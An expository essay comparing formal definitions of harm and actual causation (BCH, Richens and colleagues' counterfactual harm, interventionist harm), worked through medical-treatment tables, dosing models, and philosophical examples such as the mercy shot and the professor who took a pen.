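Halpern's *Actual Causality* has a section on the stability of causes and non-causes. Results of this kind depend heavily on which of the many definitions of actual causation is used. For instance, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proves that, under its definition, an effect always depends counterfactually on its actual cause in some simplified version of the model.

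If BCH borrowed the normality assumption to clear the officer, the heart attack would be harmless too. The contingency that counts against the officer has the first sharpshooter not shooting during a rescue attempt, which breaks the equation $S_1 = R$. If that is too abnormal to consider, the officer did no harm. But showing that the heart attack harmed Batman also meant breaking an equation, the one for whether the cannonball kills him.

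The updated definition doesn't have this problem. It counts both the heart attack and the cannonball as causes in the simplest model, so the extra variables only have to rule out the cannonball. The modified definition counts neither alone as a cause in that model, so the extra variables have to make one of them a cause. A ranking that blocked only some departures would have to treat a jammed rifle as less normal than a cannonball that hits a living man without killing him, which seems backwards.

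### Who gains in a dispute

Under BCH, this asymmetry favours whoever alleges harm. Suppose the soldier's family accuses the officer, and his lawyer offers a model without the first sharpshooter. The family can accept everything in that model, add $S_1$ and obtain a verdict of strict harm. The lawyer can add variables for the bullet's path, the cause of death or anything else, but no conservative extension will clear the officer. The lawyer has to argue that $S_1$ doesn't belong in the model, that the default should be lower, or that one of the equations is false. For example, he could argue that the current was so strong that the soldier would have drowned during the rescue attempt even if nobody had shot at him.

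With the updated definition and Halpern's normality assumption, adding a variable could remove a cause but never create one, which would favour the defence.

If a new variable only had to be conservative, the accuser's advantage under BCH would be unlimited. Suppose the soldier's cousin sneezes at home while he is in the river. Let $G$ be 1 if she sneezes, add a variable $Z = \lnot G$, and change the equation for $D$ so that the soldier also lives whenever $G$ and $Z$ are both 0. This extension is conservative because the equations never produce that combination unless someone intervenes on $Z$. In the story, $G = 1$ and $Z = 0$. If we hold $Z$ at 0 and set $G$ to 0, the soldier lives, so under BCH the sneeze strictly harmed him. The same construction works for almost any event that isn't itself an effect of the outcome.

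Nothing in the world behaves like $Z$ in this model. The new equation implies that we could have saved the soldier by keeping $Z$ at 0 while his cousin didn't sneeze, which is false whatever $Z$ stands for. The corresponding claim about the first rifle is probably true. If the officer had swum out and the rifle had jammed, the soldier would have had a good chance of living. The family would need evidence for that claim, such as how strong the current was and how well the officer could swim.

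## Two treatments with the same trial results: which equations are true

The soldier's family would need evidence about what would have happened to one man in one river. Medical researchers can assign treatments at random to thousands of patients and count the survivors. But even a perfect trial may not determine the amount of harm, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

Both teams discuss two treatments for a condition that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% survive either way. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless favour Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

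### Eight kinds of patient

Their causal model gives each patient three hidden traits, which are exogenous variables. Half of patients are robust ($R = 1$), meaning that they would recover without treatment. 40% are resistant to Treatment 1 ($S = 1$), and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2 ($A = 1$). The three traits are independent of each other. Let $Y_0$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if the patient lives with no treatment, Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 respectively:

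$$Y_0 = R, \qquad Y_1 = R \lor \lnot S, \qquad Y_2 = \lnot A$$

| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Share of patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 24% | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6% | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| Yes | Yes | No | 16% | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4% | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| No | No | No | 24% | Dies | Lives | Lives |
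| No | No | Yes | 6% | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| No | Yes | No | 16% | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4% | Dies | Dies | Dies |

If survival has utility 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected RBT harm is the share of patients who die with the treatment and would have lived without it. Treatment 1 has no such patients, so its expected harm is 0. With Treatment 2, these are the robust patients with the allergy, in the second and fourth rows, so the expected harm is 0.1.

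Beckers and colleagues get different numbers from the same patients. With survival as the default, their numerical measure is 1 for a patient whose death was caused by the treatment and 0 for any other patient. The average is 0.2 for Treatment 2 and 0.16 for Treatment 1, as long as Treatment 2 is also an option for the patients given Treatment 1. The 0.16 comes entirely from the patients in the seventh row, whom Treatment 2 would have saved.

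Treatment 2 also kills 16% of all patients when one of the alternatives would have saved them. Its score is higher only because of the last row, the 4% who die whatever the doctor does. BCH counts these deaths against Treatment 2 because the allergic reaction kills the patients before the disease can, just as Batman's heart attack killed him before the cannonball could. Beckers and colleagues think they don't need to spell out the model here, but the two treatments would tie at 0.16 unless the model had a variable for whether the disease kills the patient.

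They also let a policymaker weight the probabilities, because people often treat very small risks as zero and exaggerate others. Most people would rather have a driverless car that drives at the speed limit, for example, than a slower one with half as many fatal crashes. The weighted harm is

$$\sum_{c} w(P(c))\, H(c)$$

where $c$ runs over the contexts, $H(c)$ is the harm in each and $w$ is the weighting function. The contexts here are the eight rows of the table, so the total can depend on how finely the model divides up the patients. Suppose $w$ ignores any probability below 5% and leaves the others alone. Two of the four rows in which Treatment 2 kills then drop out, and its harm falls to 0.12. The harm of Treatment 1 stays at 0.16, which makes it the more harmful of the two. But if we leave out resistance to Treatment 1, which has no effect on anyone who takes Treatment 2, the deaths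 from Treatment 2 fall into two rows of 10% each, and its harm is 0.2 again.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

A trial of either treatment shows that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients live, but it doesn't reveal the three traits. Let $h$ be the share of patients who would die if treated and live if untreated, which is the expected RBT harm. The survival rates then determine the other three shares:

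| | Lives if treated | Dies if treated |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives if untreated** | $0.5 - h$ | $h$ |
| **Dies if untreated** | $0.3 + h$ | $0.2 - h$ |

Each row and column adds up to a survival or death rate from the trial. No share can be negative, so $h$ must be between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range fits the results. In general, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the survival rates without and with treatment,

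$$\max\{0,\; p_0 - p_1\} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\; 1 - p_1\}$$

The benefit is $0.3 + h$, so benefit minus harm is always 0.3, the difference in survival. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from website testing. If half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and half of those shown the new version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

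So "does nothing for the rest" and "kills" describe more than the trial can show. The harm of Treatment 2 is 0.1 only because robust patients are as likely as others to have the allergy. It would be 0.2 if every allergic patient were robust and 0 if none were. The BCH figure for Treatment 1, here 0.16, could also be anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the patients who die on Treatment 1 would also die on Treatment 2.

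Richens and colleagues say that their measure follows how doctors describe the risks of medicines, such as the number of patients a doctor would have to treat for one to be harmed. They add that getting from harm to risk requires assuming that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent. Under that assumption, Treatment 1 has a harm of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, the same as Treatment 2, so the example would no longer show a difference in harm between the treatments.

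They also use the gap between trial results and harm to argue against ordinary machine learning. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less expected harm and is at least as good on average. They prove that, under mild conditions on the person's utility, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, there is an environment where maximising that objective can lead to needlessly harmful actions. The proof uses pairs of environments with identical trial statistics. One action does more harm than another in the first environment and less in the second, but the objective ranks the two actions the same way in both.

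Richens and colleagues also prove that an objective that subtracts harm avoids this problem, but this holds only for a system that has the right equations. A system with only the trial statistics couldn't determine which of the two environments it was in, whatever its objective.

### Evidence that narrows the range

Traits that doctors can measure before treatment help make the bounds tighter, because researchers can work out the bounds for each group of similar patients and then average them. Kallus points out that finer groups give tighter bounds. Suppose that a blood test splits patients into two equal groups, one with 90% robust patients and the other with 10%, and that within each group resistance and allergy are as common as before and still independent of robustness.

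| | 90% robust | 10% robust | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with no treatment | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Survival with Treatment 1 | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| Survival with Treatment 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Possible harm of Treatment 1 | 0 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Possible harm of Treatment 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

Treatment 2 must harm at least a tenth of the first group, since it lowers their survival from 90% to 80%. The two ranges for all patients now barely overlap. If the test could identify robust patients without error, the ranges would shrink to single values, 0 and 0.1.

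Suppose instead that a pathologist can tell deaths from a drug's toxicity apart from deaths from the disease, and finds that all the deaths on Treatment 2 were from toxicity. This confirms the BCH figure of 0.2, because the drug caused all of the deaths. But the RBT harm could still be anything from 0 to 0.2, because we don't know how many of these patients would have recovered without the drug.

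The record is more useful for Treatment 1. The harm is 0 if the drug's toxicity killed no one and everyone who died of the disease would also have died of it untreated. A trial could contradict the second condition if some group died of the disease more often with the drug than without it. But a trial couldn't confirm it, because the drug might weaken some patients' defences while helping others just like them.

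Statisticians also tighten the bounds by assuming that patients who would do well without treatment tend to do well with it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object that such assumptions are untestable, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes both with and without treatment. Relaxing the assumptions quickly makes the bounds uninformative. Sawant and Stensrud also expect measured traits to help less when outcomes aren't simply life or death.

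In an appendix, Richens and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows the equations, a system could penalise the upper bound on harm instead of the harm itself. The true harm can't exceed the bound, so the system never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its harm aversion $\lambda$ allows.

This is safe, but it can deprive patients of a good treatment. With only the survival rates, both treatments have an upper bound of 0.2 and a score of $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$, against 0.5 for no treatment. The system therefore scores the two treatments equally, and it treats nobody if $\lambda$ is above 1.5. If the blood test is available and everyone must get the same treatment, the system ranks Treatment 1 higher and accepts it up to a $\lambda$ of about 4.3. With the true equations, it would accept Treatment 1 at any $\lambda$. Richens and colleagues note that simulations are an exception, because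 the programmer knows the exogenous variables and can rerun the same case with a different action.

### Choosing the counterfactuals openly

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) proposes a way to separate what a trial can establish from what the modeller must choose. In a fictitious trial, patients receive a random dose $t$ between 0 and 10. Their health $y$ then follows a normal distribution with mean $m(t) = 10\sin(\pi t/14)$ and variance 1. One patient, Alice, took a dose of 4 and scored 5. What would she have scored on a dose of 6?

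Two structural equations fit the trial equally well:

$$y = m(t) + u \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = m(t) + s(t)\,u$$

Here $u$ is a standard normal variable that differs from patient to patient, and $s(t)$ is 1 for doses below 5 and $-1$ for doses above 5. The average score is 7.8 on a dose of 4 and 9.7 on a dose of 6, so Alice did much worse than average. On the higher dose, she would have scored 6.9 under the first equation, which is just as far below the average, and 12.6 under the second, which is equally far above it. The first equation implies that no patient would do worse on the higher dose than on the lower one, while the second implies that about 17% would.

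People who add a noise term to an equation may not notice that they are making this choice. In an equation of the first kind, patients keep their rank whatever the dose, so the patient who does best on a dose of 4 would also do best on a dose of 6. De Lara warns that two equations that give the same results in every trial aren't interchangeable for questions about an individual.

De Lara's alternative, called a canonical representation, builds the model in two parts. The modeller first uses the trial to find, for each dose, the function that converts a standard normal score into an outcome with the right distribution. The modeller then chooses how one patient's scores on different doses are related. They could be equal at every dose, opposite, or loosely correlated. This choice never affects the first part and cannot be refuted by any data. For Treatments 1 and 2, the survival rates belong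 to the first part and $h$ to the second. The method makes the choice of $h$ easy to see and change, but gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

### The best dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues apply their measure to a real drug, the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They take their model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, which pooled five randomised, double-blind trials in schizoaffective patients. The trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which has 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. For a dose of $a$ milligrams a day, a patient's improvement is

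$$y = \theta_1 a + \theta_2 f(a) + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is a smooth curve that allows the effect to level off and then decline. The coefficients $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary independently from patient to patient, with means of 0.937 and $-1.156$ and variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default action is a dose of zero.

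In this model, the difference between a patient's improvement on the drug and on no drug follows a normal distribution with mean $\Delta = 0.937a - 1.156f(a)$ and standard deviation $g = \sqrt{0.03a^2 + 0.10f(a)^2}$. The expected harm counts only the cases in which that difference is negative, so it works out as

$$g\,\phi(\Delta/g) - \Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/g)$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

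The dose with the best average result is 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that a dose below 19.3 mg can reduce the harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average effect.

But the harm is very small. At 19.3 mg, the formula with the paper's parameters gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Only about 0.4% of patients would have done better without the drug. This is why $\lambda$ has to be as large as 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg.

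The noise term $\varepsilon$ does not affect the harm, because each patient has the same noise at every dose in the model, and it cancels out in the comparison. Suppose instead that a patient's noise on the drug were independent of their noise without it, with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points. Results at each dose would have the same spread as with shared noise of that size, so no trial could distinguish the two models. But the expected harm at 19.3 mg would be about 2 points, roughly 400 times the harm with shared noise, and about 24% of patients would have done better without the drug.

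The variances of the coefficients are also a doubtful measure of how patients differ. The meta-analysis used each trial's means and standard deviations, not individual patients' records, so the variances presumably reflect differences between trials or uncertainty about the estimates. The study illustrates well how to weigh harm against benefit once a model has been chosen, but it is weak evidence about how many patients aripiprazole harms.

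Richens and colleagues also change the model to illustrate their result about objectives. They suppose that untreated patients' outcomes vary widely and that a higher dose reduces this variation. A system that penalises variance then picks a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average outcome.

### Comparing averages instead

Some statisticians prefer to define harm without asking what would have happened to the same patient. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud describe "interventionist harm". A treatment does this kind of harm to patients with certain relevant features if their expected utility is lower with the treatment than without it. A trial can estimate both expected utilities, so the definition doesn't require knowing how one patient's two outcomes are related.

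By this definition, neither treatment harms patients in general, since both raise survival from 50% to 80%. If doctors have the blood test, Treatment 2 harms the mostly robust group, because it lowers their survival. Without the test, interventionist harm can't distinguish a drug that kills some patients and saves others from one that only saves patients.

Sawant and Stensrud's main argument for the interventionist definition is that rankings by counterfactual harm can go round in a circle. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis who can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. There are six possible outcomes, from worst to best:

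1. death
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

In one version of the example, there are four groups of patients:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
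| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(Their appendix gives the third group a full cure on weak antibiotics, but this must be a slip, because it contradicts the trial results earlier in the paper. With outcome 3, everything agrees.)

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave two thirds of patients better off and one third worse off. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also leave two thirds better off and one third worse off. A doctor who switches treatments whenever more patients gain than lose will therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics leave two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

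Sawant and Stensrud recognize that the problem comes from counting a small loss the same as a large one. But their objection doesn't affect the RBT definition, which measures each loss by the utility lost. If the default stays the same, $U - \lambda h$ gives every treatment a single score, so ranking treatments by that score can't produce a cycle.

Even if the default is always the current treatment, a doctor won't end up switching in a circle. Suppose a doctor switches only when the gain in expected utility is more than $\lambda$ times the harm, both measured against the current treatment. If switching from A to B and from B to C both pass this test, switching from A to C passes too, because the gains in expected utility add up and no patient can lose more by going straight from A to C than in the two steps combined.

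In the tuberculosis example, if the utilities are the numbers 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, so no switch passes the test. The doctor would stay with whichever treatment was already in use, which is a bias towards the status quo but not a contradiction.

Interventionist harm never produces a circular ranking either, but its ranking depends heavily on the utilities. Strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst when the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, but the order is reversed when the utilities are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

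The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defend counterfactual harm against the interventionists, arguing that a rational decision-maker shouldn't ignore it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the counterfactual and interventionist approaches always give the same answer about whether there is harm.

For life-or-death outcomes, they do agree about whether to treat if harm and benefit count equally, because benefit minus harm equals the difference in survival. They can disagree if harm counts for more, as Sawant and Stensrud accept. Of all patients, Treatment 2 saves 40% who would have died without it and kills 10% who would have lived. Someone who thinks killing a patient is more than four times as bad as failing to save one would reject it, although it raises survival by 30 percentage points.

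*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) makes the limit precise. Under the standard assumptions for a trial, one can calculate an expected loss from the data only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible treatment's outcome. The RBT harm of Treatment 2 to one patient is

$$Y_0(1 - Y_2) = Y_0 - Y_0 Y_2$$

and the product $Y_0 Y_2$ breaks this rule. A doctor who prefers Treatment 1 because it does less harm therefore needs evidence beyond the survival rates, such as how each drug works in the body or which patients would recover without it.

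## The pickpocket and the mercy shot: one model, two verdicts

In the cases so far, people who agreed about the facts could still reach different verdicts by building different models. Two stories can also have the same model even though most people judge them differently. An appendix to *Counterfactual Harm* by Richens and colleagues contains such a pair.

In the first story, Bob is walking through a marketplace with $2. Two thieves are following him, Alice and the more skilful Eve. Alice notices Eve and steals $1 before Eve can act. Eve would have taken both dollars, but Bob notices the theft, so she can no longer rob him. In the second story, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her but has a clear shot at Bob, and she kills him painlessly before the torture begins.

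Intuitively, the pickpocket harmed Bob. The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that the shooter did not.

### Two measures of the same act

Let $E$ be 1 if Eve is present and $A$ be 1 if Alice acts. $\mathit{AB}$ is 1 if Alice's theft or shot succeeds, and $\mathit{EB}$ is 1 if Eve robs or tortures Bob. The outcome $Y$ runs from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). In the marketplace it is the number of dollars Bob has left. In the other story, 2 means that he lives, 1 that he dies painlessly and 0 that he dies under torture. The equations are:

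$$A = E, \qquad \mathit{AB} = A, \qquad \mathit{EB} = E \land \lnot \mathit{AB}, \qquad Y = \mathit{AB} + 2(1 - \mathit{AB})(1 - \mathit{EB})$$

Eve is present in both stories, so $A = 1$, $\mathit{AB} = 1$, $\mathit{EB} = 0$ and $Y = 1$. Let Bob's utility be $Y$, and let Alice's default action be to do nothing.

For the total harm, we set $A$ to 0 and let the other variables change accordingly. Eve then gets to Bob, so $\mathit{EB} = 1$ and $Y = 0$. That is worse than what happened, so the harm is 0. For the path-specific harm, we leave out the arrow from $\mathit{AB}$ to $\mathit{EB}$. Eve still does nothing, $Y$ is 2, and the harm is $2 - 1 = 1$. Richens and colleagues call this second figure the direct harm.

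Both figures are correct for both stories. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, which gives the verdicts most people would expect.

The BCH definition gives the same verdict in both stories. If the default utility is 2, Alice harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The example of the car that hit the fence got the same verdict, and its model has the same equations, except that the stationary car replaces Eve and Bob's utility is halved.

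### What justifies the choice of path

Richens and colleagues argue that the theft cost Bob a dollar whatever Eve would have done. But the shooter fired because of what the shot would prevent Eve from doing, so the assessment should include that effect. They accept that the direct harm of the shot is 1, but say this measures only whether shooting someone is harmful in itself. In their view, whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind of harm we mean.

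This argument relies on Alice's motive. Suppose the shooter is instead an old enemy of Bob's who knows nothing about Eve and kills him out of spite. Only the equation for $A$ changes, since the enemy would have fired anyway. The shot still spares Bob the torture, but we no longer have the same reason to count that effect, so we should presumably switch to the direct harm. The harm would then rise from 0 to 1, even though the same thing happens to Bob. This variation supports Beckers and colleagues' complaint that the treatment of the mercy shot uses moral intuitions to defend a judgement about harm.

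Apart from motive, the stories also differ in that the pickpocket could have warned Bob, while the shooter had no better way to help. If we give $A$ a third value for a warning that saves both dollars, the theft strictly harms Bob under BCH, and its total harm is 1 if the warning is the default action. The two stories therefore share a model partly because the model omits Alice's other options. This omission probably doesn't fully explain why we judge the stories differently, since many people would still say that the pickpocket harmed Bob if she had been unable to warn him.

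Beckers and colleagues could instead use different default utilities, as they suggest for euthanasia, where people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life. If the default for a man facing torture is a painless death, H1 fails and the shot did not harm him. But H1 concerns only the outcome, so it also fails when we ask about Eve. If the default is low enough that Alice did not harm Bob, then Eve did not harm him by capturing him either, even though he would otherwise be alive.

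Beckers and colleagues also want a principled account of which paths to count before anyone relies on path-specific harm. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who measure treatment effects also choose paths to suit their question. In one of their examples, patients in a trial who don't receive a drug get extra care instead. The drug's total benefit accounts for the extra care that treated patients miss, while its direct benefit does not. A researcher can publish both figures, but a court deciding whether Alice harmed Bob needs to know which one to use.

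They offer a rough rule for measuring how harmful an action is in itself, which is to leave out any route that passes through other people's actions. This gives a harm of 1 for both the theft and the shot, so it doesn't show when to use the total harm instead. It also doesn't help with Batman's heart attack, because the route to leave out there passes through a cannonball rather than another person's action.

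### The golf clubs and the tip

In a simpler pair of cases, Batman doesn't give away his golf clubs and a customer doesn't tip a waiter. Let $G$ be 1 if the giver hands over the clubs or the money, and let the outcome be $O = G$. Beckers and colleagues point out that the two stories have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, so they distinguish the stories by the default utility, which is 0 for the clubs and 1 for a tip in the United States.

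Richens and colleagues take Batman keeping his clubs as the default action, so the harm is 0. They contrast this with a golf shop clerk who doesn't hand over clubs that the customer has already paid for. By default the clerk hands them over, so the harm is 1.

When the action alone determines the outcome, as it does here, the two kinds of baseline are interchangeable. If we set the default utility to the utility the default action would produce, an act is harmful under BCH exactly when its RBT harm is above zero. The verdicts can differ only when something else also affects the outcome, such as an allergy, a disease or a robber.

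Richens and colleagues don't give a general method for choosing a default action, but they argue that the wording of a question often implies one. They illustrate this with the two treatments from the previous section. The harms in this table follow from their model of robustness, resistance and allergy:

| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after Treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
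| A doctor ignores guidelines that require Treatment 1, treats nobody, and the patient dies | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A doctor follows guidelines by giving Treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A bystander with no duty of care doesn't treat the patient, who dies | No treatment | 0 |

The cases of the negligent doctor and the bystander also have the same model. Each person failed to give a treatment that had a 60% chance of saving the patient, and the cases differ only in the default action.

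A default utility can't separate the doctor from the bystander if the patient is the same. Anyone who thinks the disease harmed the patient must set the default above death. H1 then holds for everyone who could have saved the patient, including the bystander. The same problem arose with the robbed golfer, and Beckers and colleagues can again reply that harm doesn't imply blame. But then their definition doesn't help distinguish the bystander from the doctor.

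Richens and colleagues also raise a weaker objection. Stealing half of someone's lottery winnings seems harmful, even though being left with half a jackpot is hardly a bad outcome. A modeller using BCH can answer this by setting the default at the full jackpot, which is reasonable because the victim already owned the money.

The third row of the table shows the main difficulty with default actions. For the patient who had a rare reaction to a standard drug, the harm is 0 if the default is following the guidelines, as it was for the negligent doctor. Richens and colleagues instead compare with no treatment, because they read the question as being about the treatment's own effect. Beckers and colleagues see a conflict between letting people choose any default and saying that the context of a question implies a particular one. The two claims are compatible if people usually make clear which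 comparison they intend. But when the people in a dispute intend different comparisons, the context doesn't settle who is right.

The family and the hospital disagree about a missed tumour because they choose different default actions. If the default is a human diagnosis, as the family wants, the harm is close to 1. If the default is the hospital's policy of using the AI system, the harm is 0.

Beckers and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about the default utility, but that doesn't fit the hospital's argument. Suppose the policy saves 90% of such patients, and the hospital proposes 0.9 as the default because that is what a patient can expect. The patient's death has a utility of 0, so H1 still holds. The only default that clears the hospital is 0, and then no outcome is bad enough to count as harm. The hospital's argument works better with a default action. But if using the system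 is always the default, the system can never count as harming anyone, however many tumours it misses.

### The officer and the spy

Beckers and colleagues describe a pair of examples that is a problem for their own definition. Two soldiers are waiting for an officer to decide whether they should shoot a suspected enemy. One is loyal, and the other is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer orders, so one of them will kill the suspect whatever the officer decides.

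Let $Q$ be 1 if the officer gives the order, $L$ and $S$ be 1 if the loyal soldier and the spy respectively shoot, and $D$ be 1 if the victim dies:

$$L = Q, \qquad S = \lnot Q, \qquad D = L \lor S$$

If the officer gives the order, the loyal soldier shoots and the spy doesn't ($S = 0$). Holding $S$ at 0 and withdrawing the order saves the victim, so the order is an actual cause of the death. If the officer doesn't give the order, the spy shoots and the loyal soldier doesn't ($L = 0$). Holding $L$ at 0 and adding the order also saves the victim, so withholding the order is a cause too. The first verdict seems right, but Beckers and colleagues concede that the second is far less plausible.

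A default utility doesn't help, because the victim is dead in both versions and had the same claim to stay alive in each. Setting a default action instead does help. If the default is to give no order, an officer who gives none does zero harm on every path. For an officer who gives the order, the total harm is still 0, but the path-specific harm is 1 if we leave out the arrow to the spy.

Beckers and colleagues mention that one could appeal to the moral difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one, but they set the problem aside because it affects definitions of causation in general, not just definitions of harm.

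### Could better variables replace norms?

In a well-known example of the general problem, a bodyguard gives a victim the antidote to a poison that the assassin never used. Let $A$ be 1 if the assassin refrains, $B$ be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and $V$ be 1 if the victim survives, so that $V = A \lor B$. Halpern and Hitchcock note that the same equations describe a forest fire that lightning or an arsonist's match could each have started alone. The updated definition of actual cause counts both the lightning and the match as causes of the fire, which seems right. It therefore also counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, which most people would deny. No definition that uses only the equations can treat the two stories differently.

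One solution is the variable that Halpern suggests for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, here called $N$:

$$N = \lnot A \land B, \qquad V = A \lor N$$

To make survival depend on the antidote, we have to suppose that the assassin used the poison. The victim then survives with the antidote because $N$ becomes 1. But the updated definition also requires the victim to survive if we return $N$ to its actual value of 0, and then the poison kills him, so the antidote is no longer a cause. Under the modified definition, the antidote was previously part of a joint cause with the assassin's restraint. With the new variable, the restraint is a cause by itself, so AC3 rules out the pair and the antidote is no longer part of a cause.

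But if we add the same kind of variable to the forest fire model, for a match without lightning, the match also stops being a cause of the fire. So $N$ distinguishes the stories only if we have a reason to include it in one and not the other. We have one for the coffee story, because $N$ represents a chemical reaction that either happens or doesn't.

Halpern reports that the philosophers Blanchard and Schaffer use this example and others to argue that an account of causation doesn't need normality. He disagrees, partly because nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality, and partly because he thinks normality gives better results in some cases. Suppose a Republican wins an election in which Jack, a loyal Republican, and Jill, a Democrat, both stayed at home. Under the updated definition, both abstentions are causes of the victory, because we can imagine a closer race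 in which either of them could have elected the Democrat. But voting for the Democrat would be normal for Jill and very abnormal for Jack, so if we consider normality, only Jill's abstention is a cause. Halpern could get the same result by treating the choices of loyal voters as exogenous, but he finds this heavy-handed, and it can't represent degrees of loyalty.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a second antidote story, devised by Hitchcock, that is harder for Blanchard and Schaffer. Two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the drink, and the second adds poison only after that. The victim survives, but most people don't think the antidote caused the survival, since without the antidote there would have been no poison.

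If $P$ is 1 when the second bodyguard adds poison, then $P = B$ and $V = \lnot P \lor B$. Holding $P$ at 1 and removing the antidote kills the victim, so the antidote is a cause of survival under both definitions. Adding a variable for the neutralised poison doesn't change the verdict here, because the antidote did neutralise it. Under the modified definition, no conservative extension can change the verdict, since adding variables never turns a single-variable cause into a non-cause. The same is true of the officer who withholds the order. Anyone who uses BCH and wants a different verdict has to remove variables, change the equations or bring in norms.

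### How a ranking brings in norms

Halpern and Hitchcock use the example of a hospital with 100 doctors to show how norms can work. Only one doctor is responsible for a patient with a mild illness. That doctor forgets to treat him, and he is still ill the next day. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so if his default is to be well, all 100 strictly harmed him under BCH.

They give each possible situation a rank, where a higher number means less normal:

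| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is responsible for the patient, and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is responsible and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is responsible, and nobody treats him | 2 |
| One doctor is responsible, and a different one treats him | 3 |

The actual situation has rank 2, so we can use only situations with a rank of 2 or lower to show that a doctor's failure to act caused the illness. The situation in which the responsible doctor treats the patient has rank 1, so that doctor's failure is a cause. Situations in which any of the other doctors treats him have rank 3, so their failures are not causes. We can therefore distinguish the negligent doctor from the bystander without using a default action.

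*Graded Causation and Defaults* allows some situations to be impossible to compare in normality, and it also grades causes. One cause is better than another if the situation that shows the outcome depended on it is more normal. The paper uses this to explain why philosophers disagree about a neighbour who doesn't water someone's flowers in hot weather. Some think an omission is never a cause, some that it always is, some that it is a lesser kind of cause, and some that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. They can all accept the same equations but rank the situations' normality differently.

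Halpern and Hitchcock admit that this flexibility lets a modeller reject any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every situation that would support the claim. Beckers and colleagues object to a similar freedom in the choice of paths. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a ranking is open to criticism, because psychologists have found which norms influence people's judgements. These include what usually happens, moral rules, institutional policies, and how a heart or a spark plug is supposed to work.

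### The professor who took a pen

Knobe and Fraser used a story about a philosophy department to test the influence of an institution's policy. The receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite repeated reminders to the professors. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

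Knobe and Fraser randomly gave each participant one of two statements, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did. Participants rated their agreement from −3 to +3. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults*, the average rating was 2.2 for the professor and negative for the assistant. In a similar story where both groups could take pens, the ratings were in between.

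In the story, both groups usually take pens, so how common each action was doesn't easily explain the difference. The equations don't explain it either, because the receptionist would have had a pen if either person had left theirs, so each action is a but-for cause. Under BCH, with having a pen as the default utility, the professor and the assistant strictly harmed her equally. Under RBT, if the default actions are the ones the policy permits (the assistant takes a pen and the professor doesn't), the professor's harm is 1 and the assistant's is 0, which matches the ratings much better.

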